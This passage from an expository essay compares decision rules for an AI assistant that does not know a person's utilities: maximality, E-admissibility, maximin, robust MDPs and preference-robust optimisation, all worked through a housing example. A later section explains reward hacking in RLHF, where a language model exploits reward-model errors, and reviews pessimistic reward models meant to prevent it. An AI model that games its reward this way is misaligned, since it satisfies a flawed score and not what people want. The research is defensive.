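1. With probability 2/3 they choose the flat near work. The mean of w rises to 2/3, and that flat is worth 8 on average.
2. With probability 1/3 they choose the flat near family. The mean falls to 1/6, and that flat is worth 5 on average.

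The assistant can therefore expect 7 points if it asks first, compared with 6 if it signs for A immediately. It should ask if doing so burdens the person by less than this 1-point gain.

This calculation looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it would never start asking when no single answer would change its decision, even if two or three answers together might. To avoid this, Boutilier's 2002 model treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the agent cannot see the true state. The hidden state is the person's utility function, and at each step the agent either asks another question, incurring a penalty, or makes its final decision.

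Boutilier's model also allows for mistaken answers. An unexpected answer only makes some utility functions less probable, and later answers can raise their probability again. A method that removes from U every function that conflicts with an answer can permanently lose the true function after one mistake.

#### Where the prior comes from

Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable priors over the utilities of a wide range of users are very hard to develop, whereas bounds are usually easier to obtain and compute with. Even a simple prior can become unwieldy. In one version of the 2002 model, the number of pieces needed to describe the distribution doubles with each answer, so a single piece becomes 1,024 after ten questions. Boutilier suggests periodically approximating the distribution with a simpler one.

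Assigning equal probabilities to all values of w does not avoid the difficulty, because the result depends on the units. In the original units, the probability that the flat near work is best is 2/3. If u2 is first multiplied by 3, it is 2/5, although the uniform distribution looks like a neutral expression of ignorance in both cases.

A Bayesian can reply that the edges of U are often guesses too, and that a rough prior may be enough, for example when every prior with a mean above 1/3 leads to the same choice. An assistant with thousands of past users could also estimate the prior from their answers. I find this reply convincing for routine products with plenty of data, but much less convincing for an unusual decision about one person's life.

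It also assumes that the person has a true utility function to be uncertain about. If the person instead regards several functions as permissible, as Levi allows, a probability of 0.3 that w is below 1/4 isn't the probability of any fact about that person. The assistant can still use the numbers as weights for a compromise, but then it has to defend them as fair rather than accurate.

#### Units again

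Boutilier acknowledges in the 2003 paper that decisions under the rule depend on how the utility functions are represented. The 2002 paper had already noted in a footnote that averaging requires "calibration assumptions", and it suggested that readers worried about this think of utility as money or some other surrogate.

Changing the unit of a utility function has the same effect on the ranking as changing the prior. Giving u1 and the tripled u2 a probability of 1/2 each produces the same ranking as giving u1 a probability of 1/4 and the original u2 a probability of 3/4. Data on how many people care mostly about family therefore don't determine the choice unless the assistant also knows how much a point of u2 is worth. This objection is a reason to prefer dominance or E-admissibility, although these rules can leave more than one option. It is not a reason to prefer minimax regret, which also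 needs a common unit.

#### No limit on the loss

A choice that is close to optimal on average can still be very bad for the person who has to live with it. Boutilier and colleagues call near-optimality in expectation "cold comfort" in such a case, and report that procurement clients have objected to it. These clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing, even if a large loss was unlikely. Minimax regret provides the lowest such limit, which also caps the expected loss under any prior over U.

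They add that Bayesian methods typically cannot provide such a bound. This is true of how the averaging rule chooses, but an agent can still calculate the largest regret of the option it selects. With u2 tripled and equal weights, the flat near family averages 9 and could lose as much as 12, while the present lease averages 6 and could lose at most 9. By choosing the lease, the assistant would give up 3 points on average to reduce the largest possible loss by 3. The 3-point drop in the average is a real sacrifice if the prior comes from good data on similar people, but if someone made up the equal weights because they had no data, it is no better founded than those weights.

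## Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality and E-admissibility both compare options under one utility function at a time, so neither needs a common unit or a prior. In the housing example they differ only over the present lease (N), which maximality permits and E-admissibility rejects.

### Definitions and tests

Let S be the menu, meaning the set of available options. An option x in S is maximal if

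for every y in S, there is a u in U such that u(x) ≥ u(y).

It is E-admissible if

there is a u in U such that, for every y in S, u(x) ≥ u(y).

Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) that the conditions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Under maximality, the function that ranks x at least as high as a rival can differ from rival to rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks x at least as high as all of them.

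The present lease (N) is at least as good as the flat near work (A) when w is at most 1/4, and at least as good as the flat near family (B) when w is at least 1/2. Each condition holds for some functions in U, so N is maximal. No value of w meets both conditions, so N is not E-admissible. The better of the two flats is worth least at w = 1/3, where both are worth 4, so N is always worth at least one point less than the best option. A is best when w is 1/3 or more, and B is best when w is 1/3 or less, so both rules permit A and B. The rules reject the more expensive lease (D) because N dominates it.

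Every E-admissible option is also maximal. If x is best under some function u*, no other option is better than x under u*, so none can be better under every function in U. N shows that the converse is false.

The proof relies on the strict definition of dominance. If an option also counted as dominated when another was better under some functions and worse under none, it could be E-admissible without being maximal. For example, suppose the flat near work were also offered with a spare room for visiting relatives, worth (12, 1). A, the flat without the room, would still tie for best at w = 1, although there would be no good reason to choose it. Troffaes removes such options before applying either rule, while Bradley removes them from the E-admissible set afterwards.

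Software can apply both rules using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the utilities, and the constraints come from the person's answers.

To test whether x is maximal, the program finds the largest value of u(x) − u(y) over U for each rival y. If this value is negative for some y, then y dominates x and x is not maximal. The lease's difference from A is 3 − 12w, which has a maximum of 3 at w = 0. Its difference from B is 3 − 6(1 − w), which has a maximum of 3 at w = 1, so the lease passes the test. D fails because its difference from N is −1 at every w.

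To test whether x is E-admissible, the program imposes u(x) ≥ u(y) for all rivals at once and checks whether any function remains. For the lease, this requires w ≤ 1/4 and w ≥ 1/2, which is impossible. Jansen and colleagues give a version for strict preferences that requires the preferred outcome to be better by a margin ε and then maximises ε. If the maximum ε is positive, some function fits all the answers and makes x best.

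Troffaes counts n² − n programs for testing a menu of n options for maximality, but only n slightly larger ones for E-admissibility. With 100 options, that is 9,900 programs against 100. He also suggests first removing any option whose highest value is below another option's lowest, which takes little computation. This step removes D, which is worth at most 2, because N is worth at least 3. If we triple u2, D ranges from 2 to 6 and N from 3 to 9, so the step no longer removes D. It is still safe in any units, because it removes only dominated options.

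### Pairs, menus and lotteries

The two rules always agree on a menu of two options, because x then has only one rival. They can disagree once there are three:

| Menu | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|
| A, N | A, N | A, N |
| B, N | B, N | B, N |
| A, B, N | A, B, N | A, B |

The options that maximality permits from each pair determine which options it permits from any larger menu. This is not true of E-admissibility, because it permits N when the only alternative is one of the flats, but not when both flats are available.

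*Archimedean Choice Functions* shows that, given some background conditions, this dependence on pairs distinguishes maximality, while a property called mixing distinguishes E-admissibility. Roughly, mixing requires that an option that is unacceptable when lotteries between the available options are allowed is also unacceptable without them. Only an agent that maximises a single expected utility can have both properties. For sets of probabilities, the paper proves that the two rules agree on every finite menu only if the set has a single member.

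Lotteries explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the assistant can choose a mixture with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. Its expected utility is 1/3 × 12 = 4 under u1 and 2/3 × 6 = 4 under u2, so it is worth 4 at every w and dominates N. Any mixture of the two flats with a chance of A between 1/4 and 1/2 also dominates N. In the coin example from Troffaes, choosing bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with 80% gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bet 5 pays 2.35, so it is no longer maximal if this mixture is available.

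Once the menu contains every mixture of the housing options, both rules permit only A, B and every mixture of the two. These all tie for best at w = 1/3, where each is worth 4.

*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* also gives a dual test, which looks for a mixture of the other options that beats x, while the first test looks for a function that makes x best. When the answers are consistent and compare options in pairs, exactly one of the two searches succeeds. For the lease, no function makes it best, and a mixture such as the (4, 4) lottery beats it.

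#### The closure condition

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues establish when such a mixture must exist. They work with a convex set of probabilities, which contains every weighted average of its members. If the set is also closed (includes its boundary), then for each option that is not E-admissible, some mixture of the E-admissible options is better at every probability in the set. The same holds if the set is open and the menu is finite. The set in the housing example is closed because w runs from 0 to 1 inclusive.

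They also give an example with a set that is neither open nor closed. Here it is with weights on three utility functions in place of probabilities, and with the payoffs multiplied by five:

| Option | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −9 | 6 | 1 |

At weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three options are worth 1. This point lies on an edge of the triangle of permitted weights. Schervish and colleagues remove the point, along with the part of the edge where the first function has a smaller weight. R is then not best at any of the remaining weights. P is better than R at most of them but only ties with it along the rest of the edge, and any mixture that includes some of Q is worse than R near the removed part. No mixture beats R everywhere, so R remains maximal even though the menu includes every mixture.

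If we put the single missing point back, R becomes E-admissible, while maximality still permits the same options. The example is unlikely to matter much for a housing assistant, but it shows that a set of utility functions can contain information that pairwise comparisons cannot capture.

### Whether averages belong in U

So far U has contained every weighted average of u1 and u2. Including these averages makes no difference to maximality, because u1 and u2 alone represent the same order.

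It can matter for E-admissibility. Suppose a flat M, halfway between work and family, becomes available and is worth 5 under both functions. M dominates the lease, so the choice is between A, B and M. M is best at every w from 1/6 to 5/12. At w = 1/3, for example, it is worth 5 and the other two flats are worth 4. But M is not E-admissible if U contains only u1 and u2, because A is best under u1 and B is best under u2.

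This disagreement remains when lotteries are allowed. A mixture of A and B beats M under u1 only if the chance of A is above 5/12, and under u2 only if that chance is below 1/6. No mixture does both, so M is maximal even when every mixture is available. The theorem does not apply because a set containing only u1 and u2 is not convex.

#### The case for including them

Levi requires sets of permissible probabilities to be convex. He holds that someone in doubt about which probabilities to use should treat all those they have not ruled out as permissible. The same principle supports including averages of utilities. A person torn between a short commute and being near family has not ruled out giving the commute one-third of the weight. If U contained only the two extremes, the assistant would rule out every compromise on the person's behalf.

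An assistant may have a reason to include averages even if it knows that the person's true utility function is either u1 or u2. If it gives u1 a probability of 1/3, each option's average utility equals its utility at w = 1/3, and M has the highest. M is not the best option under either u1 or u2, but it is a good hedge. An assistant that has no settled probabilities for u1 and u2 should therefore consider every average.

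#### The case against

The person's answers may exclude some averages. Suppose that, when offered A, B and M, they turn down M without saying whether they prefer A or B. At least one of those two flats must then be better than M, so w is either below 1/6 or above 5/12. Including the averages between these ranges would bring back exactly the weights that the answer ruled out. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* drops Levi's convexity requirement and allows sets with gaps like this one. To test an option, the method runs at most one linear program for each way of satisfying the answers, so at most two here.

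Maximality handles this answer poorly because M is still better than A at w = 0 and better than B at w = 1. M therefore remains maximal on the menu from which the person just rejected it. An agent that uses maximality can learn from comparisons between two options, but it needs another way to record that a person rejected an option from a larger menu.

A sensible default is to include the averages and then remove any that the person's answers exclude. Without the averages, E-admissibility rules out M merely because it is a compromise.

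### Arguments over the present lease

When M is again unavailable, the two rules disagree about the lease. According to Levi, the economist Amartya Sen lets a rational agent choose any maximal option, and the statistician Peter Walley treats maximality as both necessary and sufficient for permissibility.

Even when the ranking has gaps, a finite menu always contains at least one maximal option and at least one E-admissible option. This is an attraction of both rules, so it is not a reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility.

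A better argument for maximality is that it satisfies what Bradley calls union consistency and Sen calls property gamma. If an option is acceptable on each of two menus, it should be acceptable when they are combined. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should still be willing to choose steak when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this condition, since it permits choosing the lease when only one of the flats is available, but not when both are.

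Levi replies that violations like this make sense when probabilities or utilities are indeterminate. The assistant may keep the lease instead of renting the flat near work because the person might care mostly about family, and instead of renting the flat near family because the person might care mostly about the commute. No single value of w supports both choices.

#### The case for E-admissibility

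Levi thinks an agent should choose an option only if it is best under at least one permissible function. He compares this with belief, where one should never judge a proposition true after ruling it out. Even someone who thinks there is one true but unknown w can agree that the agent should reject the lease, because if the lease is better than A, then w is below 1/4, and B is better than the lease.

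He also objects that maximality is insensitive to how much better one option is than another. His example has two gambles and a safe option worth 0. In the first version, each gamble pays 55 in one state and −45 in the other, with the states reversed between the gambles. In the second version, the payoffs are 45 and −55. At even odds, each gamble is worth 5 on average in the first version and −5 in the second. The safe option is therefore never best in the first version, but it is best at even odds in the second. Maximality permits all three options in both versions.

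The same thing happens with housing. If the only options were A, B and a lease worth 0.1 under both functions, the lease would be maximal, because it beats A at w = 0 and B at w = 1. It would have to be worth at least 4 to be E-admissible. At every w, one of the two flats is worth at least 3.9 points more than the lease, so this seems to me a serious defect of maximality if it is the only rule the assistant uses.

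Levi once allowed maximality in special cases. He credits the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who helped prove the closure theorem, with persuading him to give this up.

Knowing that an option is not best is a weaker reason to reject it than it sounds. If the person's true utility function is either u1 or u2, M, like the lease, is certainly not best, yet it could be a sensible choice. The more important difference is that M has the highest average utility for some probabilities of u1 and u2, whereas one of the flats has a higher average than the lease whatever probabilities an assistant assigns. The assistant therefore cannot defend keeping the lease as a hedge.

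#### Bradley's argument for maximality

A choice function takes a menu and returns some of the options on it. Bradley distinguishes two readings of its output. On the stronger reading, the function endorses every option it returns. On the weaker reading, it only rejects the others. He gives the example of a vegetarian who rejects every dish containing meat. The remaining dishes need not be equally good. Bradley suggests that choice rules for sets of probabilities may support only the weaker reading, and he treats maximality as a necessary but not sufficient condition for rational choice.

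Bradley accepts that maximality permits some poor options. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. The ten-heads bet is better only if the coin almost always lands the same way, but it is maximal. It is also E-admissible, because it is best if heads is impossible. Bradley concludes that E-admissibility does not solve this problem and also violates union consistency.

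This argument is less persuasive on the weaker reading, where accepting an option means only having no reason to reject it. When the assistant compares the lease with one flat, it has no reason to reject the lease, but that does not amount to endorsing it. Adding the other flat may supply a reason, because at every w at least one of the flats is now better than the lease. Union consistency is more compelling when acceptance means endorsement, but Bradley thinks that reading is unavailable.

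A defender of maximality could reply that we should reject an option only if we can name a better one. If the person complains that the assistant should have rented the flat near work, the assistant can answer that they might have cared mostly about family, and it has a similar answer if they name the flat near family. *Archimedean Choice Functions* instead interprets rejecting an option as being convinced that at least one of the others is better, without necessarily knowing which.

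If the assistant can use a lottery, the person can name something better than the lease. If it cannot, the dispute is over whether rejecting an option requires naming a better one. This requirement seems too strict for an assistant serving a person whose w it does not know. But for any given w, renting is better than keeping the lease only if the assistant picks the right flat, so E-admissibility still leaves it with the problem of choosing one.

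### From probabilities to utilities

Levi, Bradley, and Schervish and colleagues discuss agents with known utilities and unknown probabilities. The arithmetic is almost the same when the utilities are unknown instead, so the definitions, the linear programs, and the proof that E-admissible options are maximal still apply.

The theorem about mixtures carries over only if U is convex. Schervish and colleagues assume a known utility function partly so that convexity is "not controversial", and they acknowledge that it is controversial in general. Anyone who applies their theorem to unknown utilities must therefore decide whether U should contain the averages of its members.

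Union consistency concerns menus, so it applies whatever the agent is uncertain about. The argument about avoiding certain losses also carries over, but it favours neither rule. Schervish and colleagues prove that a finite number of bets cannot together guarantee a loss if the rule requires the agent to prefer each bet to not betting. This holds for maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule. Similarly, when utilities are unknown, a series of exchanges must leave the person better off under every utility function if each exchange does. Exchanges that a rule permits but does not require can raise further problems in sequences of choices.

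Levi's comparison with belief is harder to apply when the person has no true weight, because there is then no true utility function for the assistant to form beliefs about. His conclusion still has some support, because no ranking the person could reasonably adopt would put the lease first. But this reason depends on what a person could reasonably want rather than on what is true.

The argument from lotteries depends on whether the assistant may randomize among its options. Walley thinks it is reasonable to assume that all mixtures are available. Levi thinks this is exceptional, and points out that if it were always true, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A bettor can easily use a random number to choose a bet, but a tenant might reasonably object if an assistant chose their home that way, even if the lottery had a higher expected utility under every function in U.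 If so, the functions in U leave out something the tenant cares about.

#### When both are unknown

Further difficulties arise when the agent is uncertain about both probabilities and utilities. Suppose a flat is valuable only if a planned station opens. On one view, the flat would then be worth 10, but the chance of the station opening is 10%, so the flat's expected utility is 1. On another view, the flat would be worth only 1, but the chance is 90%, so its expected utility is 0.9. A different flat worth 2 on both views would be better on both.

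Averaging the utilities and the probabilities separately gives the flat near the station a utility of 5.5 if the station opens, and a 50% chance that it will, so the flat's expected utility is 2.75. Someone with these averages would choose the flat, although someone with either of the original views would reject it. Pairing the utility of 10 with the 90% chance favours the flat even more strongly, since its expected utility is then 9.

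Levi normally treats every combination of a permissible probability and a permissible utility as permissible. This can conflict with preserving exactly the preferences on which two views agree, which he acknowledges is a serious objection but believes he can answer. The conflict does not arise if only the utilities vary, because if two utility functions both favour an option at the same known probabilities, so does every average of them.

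Jansen and colleagues let both the utility function and the probability distribution vary, and distinguish global from local criteria. A global criterion requires a single pair of a utility function and a probability distribution to support an option against all its rivals. A local criterion lets the pair change from one rival to the next. E-admissibility and maximality differ in the same way. These criteria are harder to test because expected utility now involves products of unknown utilities and unknown probabilities. For some of the criteria, Jansen and colleagues can still use linear programs by solving one for each corner of the set of probabilities.

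### The order on which people agree

Both rules can also apply to a group, if U contains a utility function for each member. One option then dominates another when every member prefers it, and maximality permits any option that is not dominated. According to Schervish and colleagues, the statistician Leonard Savage defended a precursor of E-admissibility for cooperative group decisions.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should avoid aligning AI systems with observed human preferences before deployment. They favour "prescriptive" alignment, which starts from explicit axioms, because they think people are reasonably good at stating rational axioms but rather bad at following them. One such axiom would be that an AI system should never choose an option when everyone prefers another. This would restrict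 the system to undominated options without requiring it to measure everyone's preferences on a single scale.

Such a rule would still need data about what people prefer. Rodemann and colleagues point out that many biases in such data do not disappear as the sample grows. For example, people who answer a survey may differ systematically from those who do not. A biased sample can make a group seem to agree more than it does. Suppose a housing survey reaches only people with w of 1/2 or more. At each of these weights, the flat near work is worth at least 6 and every other option is worth at most 3, so the flat near work dominates the rest. Adding one person with w = 0 makes the flat near family and the present lease undominated again.

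Adding people can never remove an option from the undominated set, so maximality may exclude very little in a large and varied population. E-admissibility excludes more, but whether it does so sensibly depends on whether U includes the averages of the utility functions. Suppose u1 and u2 belong to two partners looking for a home together. Flat M is worth 5 to each of them, whereas A is worth 0 to one partner and B is worth 0 to the other. If U contains only the partners' functions, E-admissibility rejects M and permits A and B. Maximality permits M, and so does E-admissibility if U includes the averages.

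## Worst-case value and robust optimisation

Maximality and E-admissibility often leave the assistant with several options, while maximin usually leaves one. Maximin gives each option x in the menu S its lowest utility over U, then picks the option for which this is highest:

max over x in S of ( min over u in U of u(x) ).

In the housing example, the flat near work (A) is worth 0 at w = 0, and the flat near family (B) is worth 0 at w = 1. The current lease (N) is always worth 3, and the more expensive lease (D) is always worth 2. Maximin picks N because it guarantees the person a value of 3 whichever utility function in U is theirs, and no other option guarantees as much.

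If U includes its edges, maximin never picks a dominated option, because an option that is better under every function also has a higher worst value. A maximin choice is therefore maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, as N shows.

### What a lottery adds

Suppose the assistant may choose between the flats by lottery, with probability p of choosing A. The lottery is worth 12p under u1 and 6(1 − p) under u2. Raising p increases the first value and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. This is the mixture worth 4 at every w, and maximin ranks it above the lease.

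Each flat alone has a worst value of 0, but a lottery between them has a worst value of 4. Under a single utility function, a lottery is never worth more than its best prize, so an agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise. A maximin agent can gain from randomising because the two flats have low values under different utility functions, and the lottery averages each low value with a high one before the agent takes the minimum.

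No mixture can guarantee more than 4, because nothing on the menu is worth more than 4 at w = 1/3. The lottery is also E-admissible, like every mixture of the two flats. More generally, if the agent can choose any mixture of a finite menu, and U is convex, bounded and closed, at least one maximin choice is best under some function in U.

The guarantee of 4 applies to expected utility before the draw. If the draw selects the flat near family and the person cares only about the commute, they get 0. An assistant that applied maximin again after the draw, but before signing, would refuse that flat and keep the lease, because the lease's worst value is 3 and the flat's is 0. It can offer the guarantee only if it commits to accepting the result of the draw. Troffaes cites an argument by Seidenfeld against using maximin in sequences of decisions, where this kind of reversal can arise.

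### Replacing the minimum with its dual

With four leases, the assistant can calculate the worst value of each and compare them. With mixtures, or a budget to divide among many uses, there are infinitely many options, each with its own minimum over U. Robust optimisation often handles this with linear-programming duality, which turns the inner minimum into a maximum.

Let u be the list of outcome utilities and c(p) the probabilities that a choice p gives to those outcomes, so the expected utility of p is c(p)·u. Suppose U is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, defined by the constraints Gu ≥ h. Each row of G and h comes from one answer or bound.

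1. Give each constraint a multiplier of at least 0, and choose the list of multipliers y so that Gᵀy = c(p). Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up shows that c(p)·u ≥ h·y for every u in U. The number h·y is therefore a floor under the value of p.
2. By the duality theorem, the highest floor obtainable in this way equals the true minimum.
3. The agent can therefore choose p and y together to maximise h·y, which is a single linear program.

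For a lottery with chances a, b and n of A, B and N, the expected utility is 6b + 3n + (12a − 6b)w. With a multiplier y on the constraint w ≤ 1, the assistant maximises 6b + 3n − y, subject to y ≥ 6b − 12a, y ≥ 0 and a + b + n = 1. The smallest permitted y is the most that the lottery's expected utility can fall as w rises from 0 to 1. The flat near family (b = 1) falls from 6 to 0, so its smallest y is 6. The lottery with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3 is worth 4 at every w, so its smallest y is 0.

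The agent could instead write one constraint for each corner of U, since a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. But upper and lower bounds on 30 utilities alone produce more than a billion corners. The dual needs only 60 multipliers for those bounds, plus one for each comparison the person has made.

### Policies when the rewards are unknown

The same method extends to agents that act repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory for an agent that moves between states. In each state, the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to the next state with known probabilities. A policy specifies how it chooses actions, and a discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The agent knows only that the reward function r lies in a set R, which plays the role of U.

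A policy's return, meaning its expected total discounted reward, is

Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

where μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so. The return is linear in r, just as a lottery's value is linear in u. If R is a finite list or a polytope, the agent can find a policy with the best worst-case return by solving one linear program.

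Grand-Clément proves that if R is closed and bounded, some stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) is optimal. For every policy that uses the whole history, some stationary policy has the same μ and therefore the same return under every r. The stationary policy may have to randomise. His example has one state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Always choosing the same action guarantees only 0, while tossing a fair coin at each step guarantees an average of 1/2 per step.

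Under the usual definition of a policy, the agent observes states and actions but not rewards, so it cannot try an action to find out whether it earns a reward. This suits an assistant whose rewards stand for a person's satisfaction, which the person may never report. If the agent does observe rewards, it can expect 1/2 on the first step and 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted total is 9.5 instead of 5.

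This advantage disappears if R also contains the averages of the two reward functions. Under their equal-weight average, both actions pay 1/2, so every policy earns exactly 5. Averages can therefore matter when an agent learns from its rewards, although they made no difference to maximin in the single choice of a home, where the worst case was always at one end of the range.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1, and only the first step counts. The sensible action in the first state gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that knows it will start in the second state should take the safe action. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should toss a coin between the two actions in the second state,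 because the risky action's reward is high when the first state's reward is low. This raises its worst-case expected reward from 0 to 1/4. However, the agent would want to abandon that plan if it found itself in the second state, much as the housing assistant would want to abandon the lottery.

Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle than unknown rewards, because the return is not generally linear in the probabilities. The standard methods assume that the uncertainty about each state is separate from the uncertainty about the others, which isn't necessary when only the rewards are unknown.

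### Preference-robust optimisation

In operations research, the worst-case approach to unknown utilities is called preference-robust optimisation. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, take U to be the set of all utility functions that fit the person's choices between lotteries and meet some conditions on shape. These conditions might require risk aversion, so that each extra pound adds less utility than the last, or an S-shape, with risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. They might also require prudence, which means roughly that the person would rather face an unavoidable risk when well off than when badly off. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces the approach to work by Maccheroni, who derived conditions that characterise such worst-case decisions.

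Suppose a program has to choose between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If every candidate utility function assigns 0 to £0 and 1 to £100, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under all of them.

| What the program knows about the person | Lowest possible utility of £40 |
|---|---|
| Prefers more money to less | 0 |
| Is also risk averse | 0.40 |
| Also prefers £30 for certain to the gamble | 0.57 |

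Before the person states a preference, maximin selects the gamble over the £40, even if the program includes the constraint that they are risk averse. The worst case is the least favourable utility function, not the least favourable outcome of the gamble, and that function is a straight line for the £40. Once the person says that they prefer £30 to the gamble, the utility of £30 must be at least 0.5. Risk aversion then raises the minimum utility of £40 to 0.57, so maximin selects the £40.

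With finitely many payoffs, these conditions are all linear. Risk aversion, for example, requires that the slope of the utility function never rises from one payoff to the next. The set U is then a polytope, and the dual method applies.

Armbruster and Delage also give a version that maximises the lowest certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum that a person values as highly as the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalent can be close to £0 for an extremely risk-averse person, while that of £40 for certain is always £40, so this version selects the £40 from the start. A certainty equivalent is an amount of money, so it isn't affected if we move the zero or change the unit of a utility function. This makes the version attractive for financial choices, though money still has to serve as the common measure.

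Recent research also treats other parts of the model as uncertain. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses cumulative prospect theory, in which people value outcomes unevenly and may also distort probabilities. The agent considers a set of pairs, each made up of a value function and a distortion function, and guards against the least favourable pair. This protects the agent from wrongly assuming that the person maximises expected utility, but it makes the set larger.

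*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) takes its uncertain weights from language models rather than from people. It studies hospital operations, using a robust method that allows for a range of weights instead of a single estimate. For an outpatient clinic, the range for each weight runs between percentiles of the values the models generated. This range measures how much the models' answers vary, so it could be narrow even if the models consistently gave weights that the hospital's patients or managers would reject.

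### Pessimistic reward models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and the language model can learn to score highly by exploiting its errors, which is known as reward hacking. One precaution is to train several reward models and give each response the lowest of their scores, which is maximin with the ensemble as the set U.

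Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that this minimum is the extreme case of a more general formula. Instead of a single score r, they start with a probability distribution over possible scores. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards the low scores, but pays a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. With penalty coefficient β, the resulting pessimistic score is

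−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

A large β makes shifting probability expensive, so the score approaches the ordinary average. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the minimum. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact if the scores follow a normal curve and the multiple is 1/(2β). Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0:

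| β | Pessimistic score | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score below every model's score in the ensemble, so it is more pessimistic than maximin. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because these give poor estimates of the finer features of the distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

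Their paper derives these relations but does not test them. They cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum can do worse than the average when an ensemble is small or its members are correlated, and attribute this to the minimum ignoring every score but the lowest. Correlation causes a further problem because maximin gives no protection against a mistake that all the functions in U share. For example, if every reward model overrates long answers, so does the lowest score.

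#### An experiment with summaries

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on pairwise preferences from a standard summarisation dataset, then fine-tuned it. For each text, they found the summary that the model scored highest among 64 samples, and trained the model to lower that summary's score relative to the score of a fixed reference model's output. A second term in the training objective penalised the reward model for predicting the original preferences badly. This is a softened version of minimising over U, since reward functions that fit the data badly are penalised instead of being excluded.

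Finally, they trained language models on the ordinary reward and on the pessimistic one, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. All the trained models were versions of Pythia-1b, a small language model. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won:

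| Reward used in training | With the usual penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic reward worked. This is good evidence that pessimism prevented reward hacking in this setting. It is much weaker evidence that pessimism produces better summaries, since the best results with the two rewards differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate to 36.0%, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much pessimism. They also acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks, and the judge was a language model.

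*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism later, when the system selects among N finished responses. It subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's reward score, then selects the response with the highest adjusted score. The estimate is meant to be large for responses unlike those the reward model scores reliably.

### Gains that the worst case ignores

An agent using maximin may give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose the flat near work were worth 1,200 under u1 and 2.9 under u2. Its worst value would be 2.9, so the assistant would still keep the lease, which is worth 3 under both. It would give up 1,197 points under u1 to avoid losing 0.1 under u2.

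Maximin needs a common unit for u1 and u2 to compare their worst values. If the units are good enough for that comparison, they are good enough to show that the sacrifice is excessive. This answers a defender of maximin who might object that points of u1 and u2 have no common unit, so we can't call one difference larger.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call maximin policies conservative because they optimise against the worst possible reward function, and prefer minimax regret. They also describe a compromise by Delage and Mannor, a percentile criterion. The agent places a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, ignores a chosen share of the least favourable ones, and maximises the value it achieves under the rest.

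Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely in the original housing example. If the assistant ignores the worst 10% of cases for each option, it can count on 1.2 from the flat near work, 0.6 from the flat near family and 3 from the lease, so it still keeps the lease. The flat near work becomes the best choice when the assistant ignores more than 25% of cases. At 30%, for example, it can count on 3.6 from that flat.

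The percentile criterion is less pessimistic than maximin, but it needs a prior, which is difficult to choose. As Regan and Boutilier point out, it is not fully Bayesian and does not bound performance. It also does not account for how bad the ignored cases are. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages over the worst cases. Hahami and colleagues suggest it for reward distributions with a substantial chance of extreme scores. In the housing example, the average of the worst 30% of cases is 1.8 for the flat near work, so the choice under CVaR is to keep the lease.

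### How large to make the set

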